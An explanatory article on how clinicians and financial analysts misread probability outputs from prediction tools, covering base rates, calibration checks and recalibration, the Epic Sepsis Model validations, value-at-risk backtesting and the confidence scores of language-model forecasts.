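# Presenting AI probabilities to clinicians and financial analysts: how they are misread, what harm follows and what reduces it

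## What these tools output and what can go wrong in the reading

Hospitals, insurers, lenders and investment firms use software to predict how likely a patient is to deteriorate, how long a hospital stay will last, what a house will sell for or how much a portfolio could lose. Nearly all of these outputs are estimates. If a model gives a patient a 20% chance of a disease, and the figure is accurate, four in five such patients do not have it. The professionals who receive these estimates still have to decide whether to start an antibiotic or approve a loan. Researchers in medicine, psychology and finance study whether the number is right, whether the reader understands it, and how much it affects the decision.

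Clinical decision support is the usual medical term for software that gives clinicians patient-specific predictions, alerts or recommendations. Evans (2026) calls these systems "data-driven" when their predictions come from statistical or machine-learning models of large patient datasets. Finance has no single equivalent term, though credit scores, automated house valuations and market-risk models serve a similar purpose.

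Two invented examples, one clinical and one financial, illustrate these outputs. A hospital runs a tool that uses vital signs and laboratory results to estimate each inpatient's probability of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A mortgage lender runs a model that forecasts the sale price of a house as a median of $400,000, with an 80% prediction interval of $370,000 to $430,000. Half of such houses should sell for more than the median. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, so about one such house in five should sell for less than $370,000 or more than $430,000.

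The "should" in those sentences depends on calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the patients to whom a calibrated tool gives 20%, about 20% have sepsis. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well a tool ranks cases that will have the event above those that will not. Developers often report it as the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Halving every probability from the sepsis tool would make them all wrong but leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged. A high AUC therefore does little to help a clinician interpret one patient's probability. A clinician interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* made the related complaint that a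 model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be poor if it strikes the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand.

### The base rate

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 inpatients, of whom 50 have sepsis. The base rate, meaning how common the event is among the cases on which the tool is used, is 5%. The tool flags 30 of the 50 (a sensitivity of 60%) and also 95 of the other 950 (a specificity of 90%, since it leaves nine in ten of them alone). That makes 125 flagged patients, of whom 30 have sepsis:

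30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

This share of flagged cases that have the condition is the positive predictive value. Three in four alerts are false, even though the tool does not flag about 90% of the patients without sepsis. Of the 875 patients the tool does not flag, 20 (2.3%) have sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowers the risk to a bit under half the base rate.

The share of the tool's alerts that are true changes with the base rate, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 patients on a ward where 1% have sepsis, it would flag 6 of the 10 septic patients and 99 of the 990 others, so only 5.7% of its alerts would be true. In an intensive care unit with a base rate of 20%, 60% would be true. The calculation is sometimes easier in odds. An alert is six times as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without (60% against 10%). Multiplying the odds of sepsis before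 the alert by this factor, the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 19 become 6 to 19, which is 24% again.

### The forms in which a prediction arrives

Readers rarely see a model's full output, because somebody has chosen how to present it and every presentation leaves something out. The sepsis rows below all describe the same patient, who has a 22% probability of sepsis according to the tool.

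| Form | What the reader sees | What the form drops |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Sepsis risk 22% | How much evidence lies behind the figure |
| Score | 61 out of 100 | The probability; 61 is only a place on the vendor's scale |
| Colour band | Amber | Where in the band the patient lies |
| Alert | Possible sepsis | Everything except that the risk passed a cut-off |
| Point forecast | $400,000 | The spread of likely prices |
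| Interval | $370,000 to $430,000 | How far outside the range a price may fall |
| Prose | "Findings are concerning for sepsis; treat promptly." | Often the number itself, and the case against |

A percentage can hide a difference that matters for what to do next. One patient may get a 22% risk of sepsis because the model learned from thousands of similar patients, about 22% of whom had it. Another may get 22% because the training data included almost nobody like him. The uncertainty in the first case is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance, and in the second it is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, most clinical systems merge the two into a single confidence score, although aleatoric uncertainty calls for managing a risk that nobody can remove and epistemic uncertainty calls for more data or an expert's opinion. A percentage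 can also go out of date. *CURE-AI*, a proposal for uncertainty displays, points out that probabilities, error bars and heatmaps are static, while new results keep entering the patient's record.

Colour bands and alerts need a threshold, the probability above which a tool raises an alert or assigns a category. The choice of threshold reflects a view about which mistakes do more harm. If the amber band runs from 10% to 25%, patients at 11% and 24% look identical, while a patient at 26% looks like a different kind of case. For warnings about drug side effects, *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends adding a short excerpt of the evidence, a confidence band and a suggested next action. A tool can also use selective prediction, which means withholding predictions judged uncertain or likely to mislead. Readers then need to know whether a blank space means low risk or no prediction.

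The step from interval to point forecast is the one that can cost the lender money. Suppose the bank lends $380,000 against the house. If the model's errors follow a normal curve with the stated interval, there is about a 20% chance that the house would sell for less than the loan, but the $400,000 point forecast alone makes the loan look covered. Restoring the interval helps, but the price can still fall below its lower end. If the misses fall evenly on both sides, one house in ten should sell for less than $370,000. Value at risk (VaR), a standard measure in banking, has the same limitation. It is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a set period. A one-day VaR of $10 million at 1% means that losses should exceed $10 million on two or three trading days a year, but it doesn't show whether the loss on those days is $11 million or $100 million.

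When a language model writes up a prediction, it can leave out the probability or surround it with claims that have none. The prompt in *Long Short-Term Memory–GPT-4 Integration for Interpretable Biomedical Signal Classification*, a proof of concept built on an older OpenAI model, shows how this can happen. Software inserts a predicted label and a confidence percentage into a template. The template's instructions call for an explanation, the clinical significance and recommended follow-up, in a response that is "professional, clear, and actionable". The designers described the output as decision support only, but the template doesn't include instructions to give alternative diagnoses or explain what the confidence figure means. A reader may therefore see a well-argued case for a label with a confidence of 60%.

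İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, warn that fluent explanations can create an impression of certainty where the evidence is thin or conflicting. They also separate confidence in a model's prediction from confidence in the biomedical evidence under it, which a smooth summary tends to blend. Their paper is a review, so it gives a reason to expect this effect but doesn't measure its size. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues survey the literature on what deployed systems show their users. They start from the position that uncertainty in both the data and the algorithm should inform a clinician's decisions about individual patients.

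### Clinicians misjudge probabilities without AI too

Not all of this is due to software. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a paper survey of American primary care practitioners, conducted between June 2018 and November 2019. Of the 723 practitioners invited, 553 answered every question, and slightly over half of those 553 were doctors still in training. The survey described four ordinary patients and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel derived the right answers from published evidence. The table gives the median estimates, with the evidence-based answers in brackets.

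| Condition and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

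Morgan and colleagues summarise this as overestimation by 2 to 10 times, which understates the error for breast cancer, where the median estimate before the mammogram was around 20 times too high. They attribute most of the error to practitioners' beliefs about how common the disease is in such patients. To see how practitioners interpreted the test itself, they calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each person's estimates before and after the result. The median ratio for the urine culture matched the evidence. For a positive stress test it was 21, where the evidence supports 2 to 2.7, and for a negative mammogram it was 1, which means the result did not change the estimate.

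Another question gave every number needed to work out the chance that a person with a positive test result has a disease. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive and so do about 50 who are not, so the chance is roughly 1 in 51, or 2%. The median answer was 95%, which is the test's specificity misread as its positive predictive value.

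In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) gave adapted scenarios to 414 family physicians in Istanbul and got the same answer, 95%, to the same question. The clinical scenarios deserve a little more caution because their correct answers are estimates, whereas the answer to the arithmetic question can be calculated exactly. For pneumonia before the X-ray, the American panel settled on 25–42%, while the Turkish team used 5% for its own version of the case.

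Other evidence suggests that many physicians ignore the base rate rather than handle it badly. In the experiment that *Post-test Probability According to Prevalence* discusses, one group of physicians received no information on prevalence, which made the question unanswerable. The researchers expected that group to leave the question blank more often, but it did not. Prevalence had no influence on the estimates of about 90% of the physicians.

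These findings may apply only partly to AI tools, because the respondents had to produce a probability themselves, whereas a tool can supply one. A calibrated percentage could in principle spare the reader the calculation, and the survey gives a slight hint of this. Estimates of ischaemia before testing were more accurate than those for the other conditions, and Morgan and colleagues suggest that the calculators available for that disease may have taught practitioners something. An alert or a score still leaves the calculation to the reader. A physician who sees "possible sepsis" beside a claim of 90% specificity has to do the same calculation that most respondents got wrong. The paper mentions investors' inflated expectations of stock returns as a parallel but has no data of its own on them.

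### Four different failures

When a professional handles a prediction badly, at least four things may have happened, and the remedy for one can be useless against another.

The reader may take a probability for a fact. A doctor who treats the sepsis alert as a diagnosis stops looking for other causes, such as a bleed or a drug reaction, which explain three alerts in four. A loan officer records the $400,000 estimate as the house's actual value. Some clinicians do treat test results as certain. In the survey, at least a quarter of respondents put the probability of pneumonia at 100% after a positive X-ray. There is less direct evidence for AI scores. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* (Ji and Wang, 2026) describes how a pregnant woman may hear a risk score as a verdict, but it explicitly extrapolates from studies of prenatal screening and focuses more on patients than on clinicians.

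The number itself may also be wrong, and the reader may trust it. If the developers fitted the sepsis tool where 5% of inpatients had the condition, and a hospital installs it on a ward where 1% do, the screen will still imply 24% for a typical alert when the true figure is 5.7%. A doctor who understands what 24% means will still be misled. *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), in describing a planned competition on clinical prognosis, states that decision-support models are frequently overconfident on unusual patients and on data that differ from those they learned from. İlgen and colleagues make the same point about miscalibrated models in genomics. Somebody has to check the tool against local outcomes, because better teaching about probability won't correct the number.

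A third possibility runs the other way: the number is sound and the reader gives it less influence than its accuracy warrants. This is under-weighting. Psychologists measure the influence as the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves. An appraiser who values the house at $440,000, sees the model's $400,000 and settles on $430,000 has moved $10,000 out of $40,000, a weight of 0.25. Whether that is too little depends on who is more accurate. If both sets of errors are unbiased and independent of each other, the best weight on the model is

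(appraiser's error variance) / (appraiser's error variance + model's error variance)

If the appraiser's typical error is twice the model's, the appraiser's error variance is four times as large, so the model's weight should be 0.8 and the estimate should have come down to $408,000. The hospital equivalent is a nurse who has seen so many false alarms that they no longer check the patient again after an accurate risk estimate of 24%.

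Finally, the reader may understand the estimate, doubt it with good reason, and have to follow it anyway. An employer can turn a forecast into a rule, such as no loan above a set share of the price the model estimates, or no payment for hospital days beyond the predicted stay. The professional then has no power to override the tool, meaning to depart from its output. The pressure can also be informal. Ji and Wang note that clinicians may feel obliged to comply with a score because of liability. Changing the display will not help a reviewer who already knows the forecast may be wrong but has to follow it.

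These cases can look alike to an observer. A loan officer who lends against a model's valuation of $400,000, despite an appraisal of $425,000 that later proves right, may have taken the model's figure as exact, may have had no way of knowing that the model tends to undervalue property in that district, or may have been following bank policy.

For the same reason, following wrong advice does not prove that the reader thought it certain. Suppose someone correctly believes that a tool is right nine times in ten and has nothing else to go on. Their best policy is to follow it every time, even though they will be wrong in one case in ten and are never more than 90% confident. Decisions can also depend on how harmful each kind of error would be. In the American survey, the median estimate of the probability of pneumonia after a negative X-ray was 50%, yet 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed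 antibiotics. The estimate was far too high, which is a separate error, but a doctor who believed it could reasonably treat if missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than prescribing needlessly.

Effort also affects how often people correct AI suggestions. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. The extra work gave them no new reason to think a suggestion was true, so the lower correction rate is weak evidence of stronger belief. Researchers often classify such results as automation bias, which means accepting an automated output despite contrary evidence, or missing what the tool did not flag. The term doesn't specify what the person believed.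 To find out whether readers took the output as settled, experimenters have to ask them for a probability, as Morgan and colleagues did, or at least for their confidence. Many experiments record only whether the participant agreed.

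## Checking that the stated probability is true where the tool is used

A doctor can understand a stated probability of 20% correctly and still be misled if only 12% of patients given that figure have the disease. A single case cannot reveal the error, because 20% is compatible with the patient having the disease or not having it. To check the tool, a hospital needs past predictions with known outcomes. It groups predictions with similar probabilities, adds up the probabilities in each group to get the expected number of cases, and compares that with the number that occurred.

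Here is how that might look for 1,000 patients in an invented hospital.

| Stated risk | Patients | Events expected | Events observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 20 | 2.9% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 24 | 12% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 27% |

The tool gave 200 patients a 20% risk, so about 40 should have had the event, but only 24 did. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the true risk were 20%, the count would vary between batches of 200 with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 5.7, and fewer than one batch in 200 would have 24 or fewer events. With only 25 patients, the same observed rate would mean 3 events where the tool predicted 5. That would be weak evidence that the tool is wrong, because 3 or fewer events would occur about one time in four even if the true risk were 20%.

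Researchers often condense such a table into one figure. One option is the ratio of observed to expected events, which here is 71 to 115, or 0.62. This ratio can be a perfect 1 when errors cancel, for instance if a tool overstates high risks and understates low ones. The calibration error avoids this by averaging the size of the gaps between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of patients in each group. In the table it is 4.4 percentage points. Real studies tend to use more groups than this table. *Predicting Textbook Oncological Outcomes with Machine Learning*, a study of cancer surgery, split its predictions into tenths and plotted the average prediction in each tenth against the observed rate.

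Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, called this property the Achilles heel of predictive analytics. According to the guidance paper *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), it matters most when a model moves to a new setting, since developers who test a model on the population that supplied its training data have less reason to expect a mismatch. The paper warns that miscalibration leads to systematic overtreatment or undertreatment. If the invented hospital treats everyone whose stated risk exceeds 15%, it will treat all 200 patients in the middle row, although their actual risk is below that cut-off.

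### Recalibrating on local data

The usual repair leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. An analyst converts each stated probability to odds, takes the logarithm, and fits a logistic regression to the local outcomes:

new log-odds = a + b × (old log-odds)

The intercept, a, raises or lowers every patient's risk together. The slope, b, spreads the risks further apart or pulls them closer together. In the table above, b can stay at 1, because multiplying all the odds by 0.55 turns 5%, 20% and 40% into 2.8%, 12% and 27%, almost exactly what the hospital observed.

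As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot rescue a tool that ranks them badly.

*Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults within mental health* applied an existing model of the risk of falling to adults who used mental health and learning disability services. About 60% more falls occurred than the model predicted, a ratio of observed to expected falls of 1.604. Logistic recalibration brought the ratio to 1.000 and left the AUC at 0.777. This kind of fitting always produces a ratio of 1.000 on the patients used for the fit, so the result doesn't show that the correction would work for other patients. The cancer surgery study used a harder test, fitting its correction on one set of patients and checking it on another.

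### When the disease is rarer than where the model was built

A hospital that has just bought a tool has no local outcomes to recalibrate it with, but the hospital can make a rough correction if it knows its own base rate. Suppose a model was developed at a hospital where 10% of patients had the disease, and was well calibrated there. A clinic where 2% of patients have the disease now uses the model, which gives one patient a 40% probability of having it.

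- Odds of disease where the model was built: 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9
- Odds of disease at the clinic: 0.02 / 0.98 = 1/49
- Odds the model states for this patient: 0.40 / 0.60 = 2/3

Dividing 2/3 by 1/9 gives 6, so the patient's signs and test results raised the odds of disease to six times those of the average patient at the original hospital. The clinic should multiply its own starting odds, 1/49, by 6. This gives odds of 6/49, which is a probability of 6/55, or about 11%. A doctor who relies on the 40% figure overestimates the risk nearly fourfold.

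The calculation assumes that patients with the disease have the same spread of scores in both places, and that patients without it do too. Either assumption can be wrong. Patients with the disease may come to the clinic earlier in their illness, with milder signs, so fewer of them reach a score of 40%. Patients without the disease may have other chronic conditions that push their scores up. In either case, the true figure would be below 11%.

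Adjusting the probability can also correct for the same difference twice. If the disease is rarer at the clinic only because its patients are younger, and age is one of the model's inputs, the model already gives them lower probabilities. A quick check is to average the model's predictions over the clinic's patients. An average near 2% suggests that the model already accounts for the difference and the 40% needs no adjustment.

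In the recalibration formula, a base-rate correction changes the intercept a and leaves the slope b at 1, which is sometimes enough. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* tested a model across regions and periods. Its ranking of patients held up while its calibration varied, and methods that re-estimated only the intercept generally performed consistently. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, which concerned lung inflammation after radiotherapy, re-estimating the intercept fixed the average risk but left the slope wrong, so the researchers had to refit both. A hospital can't know in advance whether changing the intercept will be enough, so the base-rate correction is best treated as a temporary measure until it has local outcome data.

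### Small hospitals and changing patients

Some hospitals will wait a long time to collect enough outcomes to recalibrate a model. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a score for unplanned readmission or death within 30 days at one urban academic hospital and two smaller hospitals in mostly rural parts of Tennessee. Under statistical guidelines, each site needed roughly 14,000 to 16,500 patients to recalibrate the score properly. The academic hospital had 42,303 patients, but the smaller hospitals had only 3,187 and 905.

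Recalibrating on the small hospitals' own data brought the predictions closer to the truth on average but made them more erratic. Pooling the three hospitals' data provided enough patients but helped little, because 88% to 97% of them came from the academic hospital and the result fitted those patients. Brown and colleagues also tried duplicating existing records until the small hospitals reached the required sample size. This worked for the larger of the two but failed for the one with 905 patients, where they suspect the correction overfitted. In a separate simulation with intensive-care data, artificial patient records generated by deep-learning models improved calibration more than the alternatives did. This is promising, but neither copied nor artificial records add new outcomes, so a hospital should not treat the larger sample as stronger evidence. The hospitals where an imported model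 is most likely to be wrong may therefore be the least able to detect its errors.

A tool that passes one check can also become miscalibrated later, because treatments change, laboratories replace their equipment, and a hospital may start admitting sicker patients. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* notes that only a few studies have examined models after release. It examined whether the calibration of a malnutrition model in daily use at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York had changed since release for particular groups of patients. Checking groups separately matters because errors in one group can cancel errors in another. If 200 patients are each given a 20% risk and 40 have the event, the tool looks perfectly calibrated, even if the event occurred in 30 of the 100 oldest patients and 10 of the other 100.

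Checking a tool after release is also difficult because doctors act on its predictions. If a tool correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating without prompt treatment, and that treatment prevents half of the expected deteriorations, the hospital will record 20 and may conclude that the tool overestimates risk. Recalibrating it to 20% would then understate the risk to similar patients if they go untreated. Running the tool for some months with nobody seeing its output avoids this problem, and is easiest before the tool goes live.

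### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the most closely studied case. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The software recalculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which tests a model on patients who were not in the data used to build it. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays at their own medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of those stays.

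The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, and the researchers also judged its calibration poor. If the hospital had raised an alert at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18% of all patients and missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary for general readers, staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

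Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before use, and that in this example the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

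A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but it would also have missed more cases, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on any threshold. Flagging the 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics was a real benefit, since earlier treatment could have mattered a great deal to them. The model flagged about 38 patients for each of them.

Singh attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures mainly to a disagreement about the definition and timing of sepsis, and said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way partly predicts what clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and left out alerts that came after clinicians had acted.

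Other sites had results similar to Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites, and obtained an AUC of 0.65. Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Epic's figure was more accurate for its Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The pooled AUC was 0.79, compared with Epic's 0.80.

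Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can train on their own records. Three evaluations appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) tested a locally trained copy that ran silently through 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues) tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area.

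| Evaluation | Version | AUC per hospital stay | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, untuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Part of the difference between the first row and the others comes from changes in the definition of sepsis. But Wong and colleagues also ran the older model on the same patients, and the newer one did better at every site. The newer model ranks patients well, but most of its alerts are still false because few patients have sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC of the four health systems, 0.92, yet only 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis. The figure was 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, which had an AUC of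 0.85 but where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The score now ranks patients better, but it is still not a probability. Because it runs from 0 to 100, it is easy to mistake for a percentage, but Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In their data, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold, however high. The same score also means different things at different hospitals. To flag 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need one of 37. With those thresholds, a patient with a score of 25 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

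Dutta and colleagues also rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the calibration error. It was 0.05 under the definition of sepsis that the model was trained on, and 0.06 and 0.07 under two others. The researchers called the calibration relatively poor. An error of five percentage points is large given that only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis under the first definition. A screen that displayed 2.9% for every patient would have had an error close to zero, but it would not have helped clinicians identify who had sepsis. Recalibration also cannot make one percentage correct for every definition of sepsis. Under the definition used for American hospital quality reporting, only 1.2% of the same encounters counted as sepsis, so a percentage that is right for one definition will be wrong for the other. A display labelled "sepsis risk" does not show the reader which definition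 applies.

The figures in the table also don't match what clinicians experience, because they treat a hospital stay as a single prediction, while the software produces a new one every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. This is close to common practice, but it uses the outcome to choose which predictions to count. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the share of alerts that were true fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

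Other evaluations found a much smaller drop. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 over four. Their models were tuned locally, which may explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged performance across separate calculations for each hour after admission, so their model's score did not benefit from sepsis being more common in the first hours. The low figure of 0.62 is therefore best read as one system's result under a strict method. In all three evaluations, the share of true alerts was low when the researchers judged predictions one by one over a few hours.

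Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live use may have made their results look better. Their definition of sepsis requires orders for a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which then helps to confirm the alert. They found no rise in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version came into use, which makes a large distortion less likely.

### House prices, trading losses and recessions

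The lender from the previous section can test its house-price model much as a hospital tests a risk score. Over 200 sales, about 40 prices should fall outside their 80% intervals, and if 60 do, the intervals are too narrow. The lender should separately count the prices that fall below their intervals, since those are the ones that leave a loan uncovered. It should also check the width of the intervals, because a range of $200,000 to $600,000 for every house might pass the test but be too wide to be useful.

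Banks test value at risk (VaR) by counting breaches, the days on which the loss exceeds the VaR. With a 99% one-day VaR, a bank expects 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days, or about a year. The actual number will vary. If the model is right and breaches are independent from day to day, the chances are as follows.

| Breaches in 250 days | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 1 to 4 | 81% |
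| 5 to 9 | 11% |
| 10 or more | about 0.03% |

Ten breaches in a year are close to proof that the model understates losses. Five are a reason to look harder, though a sound model will produce five or more in about one year in nine. A low count is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. If losses actually exceed the VaR on 2% of days, twice the stated rate, the bank still has about a 44% chance of seeing four breaches or fewer in a year, which looks unremarkable. Several years of data would better distinguish a sound model from one like this, if the portfolio and the market stayed similar throughout.

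Even when the number of breaches is correct, their timing can reveal a problem with the model. Three breaches in 250 days is about right, but if all three came in one week, the model was too slow to react when the market turned. A bank can test for this by checking whether breaches are more frequent on the day after a breach. If the model is working, the chance of a breach on that day should still be 1%.

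Outcomes that move together cause more serious trouble for credit ratings. These are also probability claims of a sort, because a top rating implies that default is very unlikely. Mortgage-backed securities, the investments at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, pay investors out of a pool of home loans. In an invented example, a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and investors in the safest slice lose money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million.

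Suppose instead that the 5% is an average over two conditions: a 10% chance of a housing slump, in which each mortgage has a 32% chance of default, and a 90% chance of normal conditions, in which each has a 2% chance. In a slump, more than 20 defaults are almost certain, so the safest slice has about a 10% chance of a loss. An analyst could have the right probability for every mortgage and still underestimate the security's chance of a loss by a factor of millions.

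Checking past performance might not expose the mistake. If each year has an independent 10% chance of a slump, a five-year record has a 59% chance of containing none. In that case all the securities would have paid in full, and the rating would look justified. A record of a thousand securities would hardly help, because a slump hits them all at once, so the thousand outcomes amount to little more than five observations, one for each year.

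Recession forecasts provide even fewer outcomes to count. Suppose one economist's model puts the chance of a recession within a year at 100%, a colleague's puts it at 70%, and no recession comes. This proves the 100% forecast false but not the 70% one, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% will see no recession three times in ten. The outcome is still some evidence against the 70% forecast. A forecast of 40% would have given a 60% chance of no recession, twice the 30% implied by the 70% forecast, so the odds between the two shift by a factor of two in favor of the 40% forecast. Refuting the 70% model with any confidence takes a run of forecasts. If a calibrated model gave a 70% chance on 20 separate occasions, 8 or fewer recessions would follow in only about one in 200 such runs.

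Testing a 12-month forecast on 20 separate occasions could take 20 years. Issuing a new forecast every month adds few independent tests, because successive forecasts cover mostly the same months.

Logistic recalibration cannot correct a stated 100% either, because 100% corresponds to infinite odds, which remain infinite after any finite adjustment. The 100% may come from rounding in the display. Software that rounds to the nearest whole number shows 99.6% as 100%, so an estimate that should be wrong once in 250 times looks as if it should never be wrong. Showing "over 99%" would avoid this.

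### Confidence figures from language models

Language models produce confidence figures on request, and a user can test them like any other stated probability if it is clear what the figure refers to. The user can check "80% confident that earnings will rise" against next year's accounts. To check "80% confident in earnings of $2.10 a share", someone must first define how close to $2.10 counts as right.

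*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, a working paper by Li, Shen and colleagues (2023, revised October 2025), examined the confidence scores that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, attached to its financial forecasts. The researchers gave the model each of 7,114 earnings announcements from 1,000 companies, together with the financial statements, and asked it to predict earnings per share one year ahead and state its confidence. The announcements came from the year before and the year after April 2023, when the model's training data ended.

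The model's stated confidence tended to be higher when, by the researchers' measures, it interpreted the text and handled the numbers better. This is evidence about how well the scores rank forecasts, not about whether they are calibrated. The forecasts became less accurate for announcements made after the model's April 2023 cutoff, but the stated confidence did not systematically fall. An analyst reading those scores would have had no warning that the forecasts were for a period beyond the model's training data. The researchers repeated their main tests with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and reached the same main conclusions, though with a shorter period after the cutoff.

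Li and colleagues suggest combining the confidence score with other signs of quality. One sign is whether the model picks out the same financial measures that human analysts emphasise for that company. Forecast errors were 16.8% lower where this overlap was one standard deviation higher. Forecasts that showed more of these signs were more accurate. The combined score only sorts forecasts into better and worse, so a user who wants a probability would have to calibrate the score against actual results.

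The cutoff also affects how to run that test. A model's training data may contain hints of what later happened to a company, which makes its forecasts for past dates look better than they would have been at the time. A bank that calibrates confidence scores on past years could find that forecasts scored at 80% are right 80% of the time in the test but less often once the tool is in use. The bank therefore has to test the model on events that happened after the cutoff, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Hospitals that display a language model's confidence beside a suggested diagnosis have the same reasons to test it on recent local cases. Exam questions are a poor substitute because one of the listed answers is always correct, and the questions don't reflect the clinic's base rates.

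## Measuring how professionals respond to right and wrong predictions

Even a well-calibrated tool is sometimes wrong, so its value depends partly on whether professionals follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong. In the basic trial, professionals judge a set of cases alone and with the tool, and researchers compare both sets of judgements with the correct answers. Good tools make few mistakes, so researchers often deliberately include wrong outputs to have enough to study.

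Suppose a radiologist judges 100 scans and gets 80 right on her own, while the tool gets 85 right.

| Before she sees the tool's output | Scans | Right after she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| She and the tool are both right | 70 | 70 |
| Only the tool is right | 15 | 9 |
| Only she is right | 10 | 6 |
| Both are wrong | 5 | 0 |

She changed nine answers from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, so her score rose from 80 to 85. A study that counted only agreement with wrong advice would leave out the nine corrections.

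She accepted 60% of the tool's corrections and 40% of its errors. These two rates describe her behaviour better than the five-point gain, because the gain depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the researchers had made the tool wrong on a random half of the scans, she would have made about 6 helpful changes and 16 harmful ones at the same rates, and her score would have fallen to 70.

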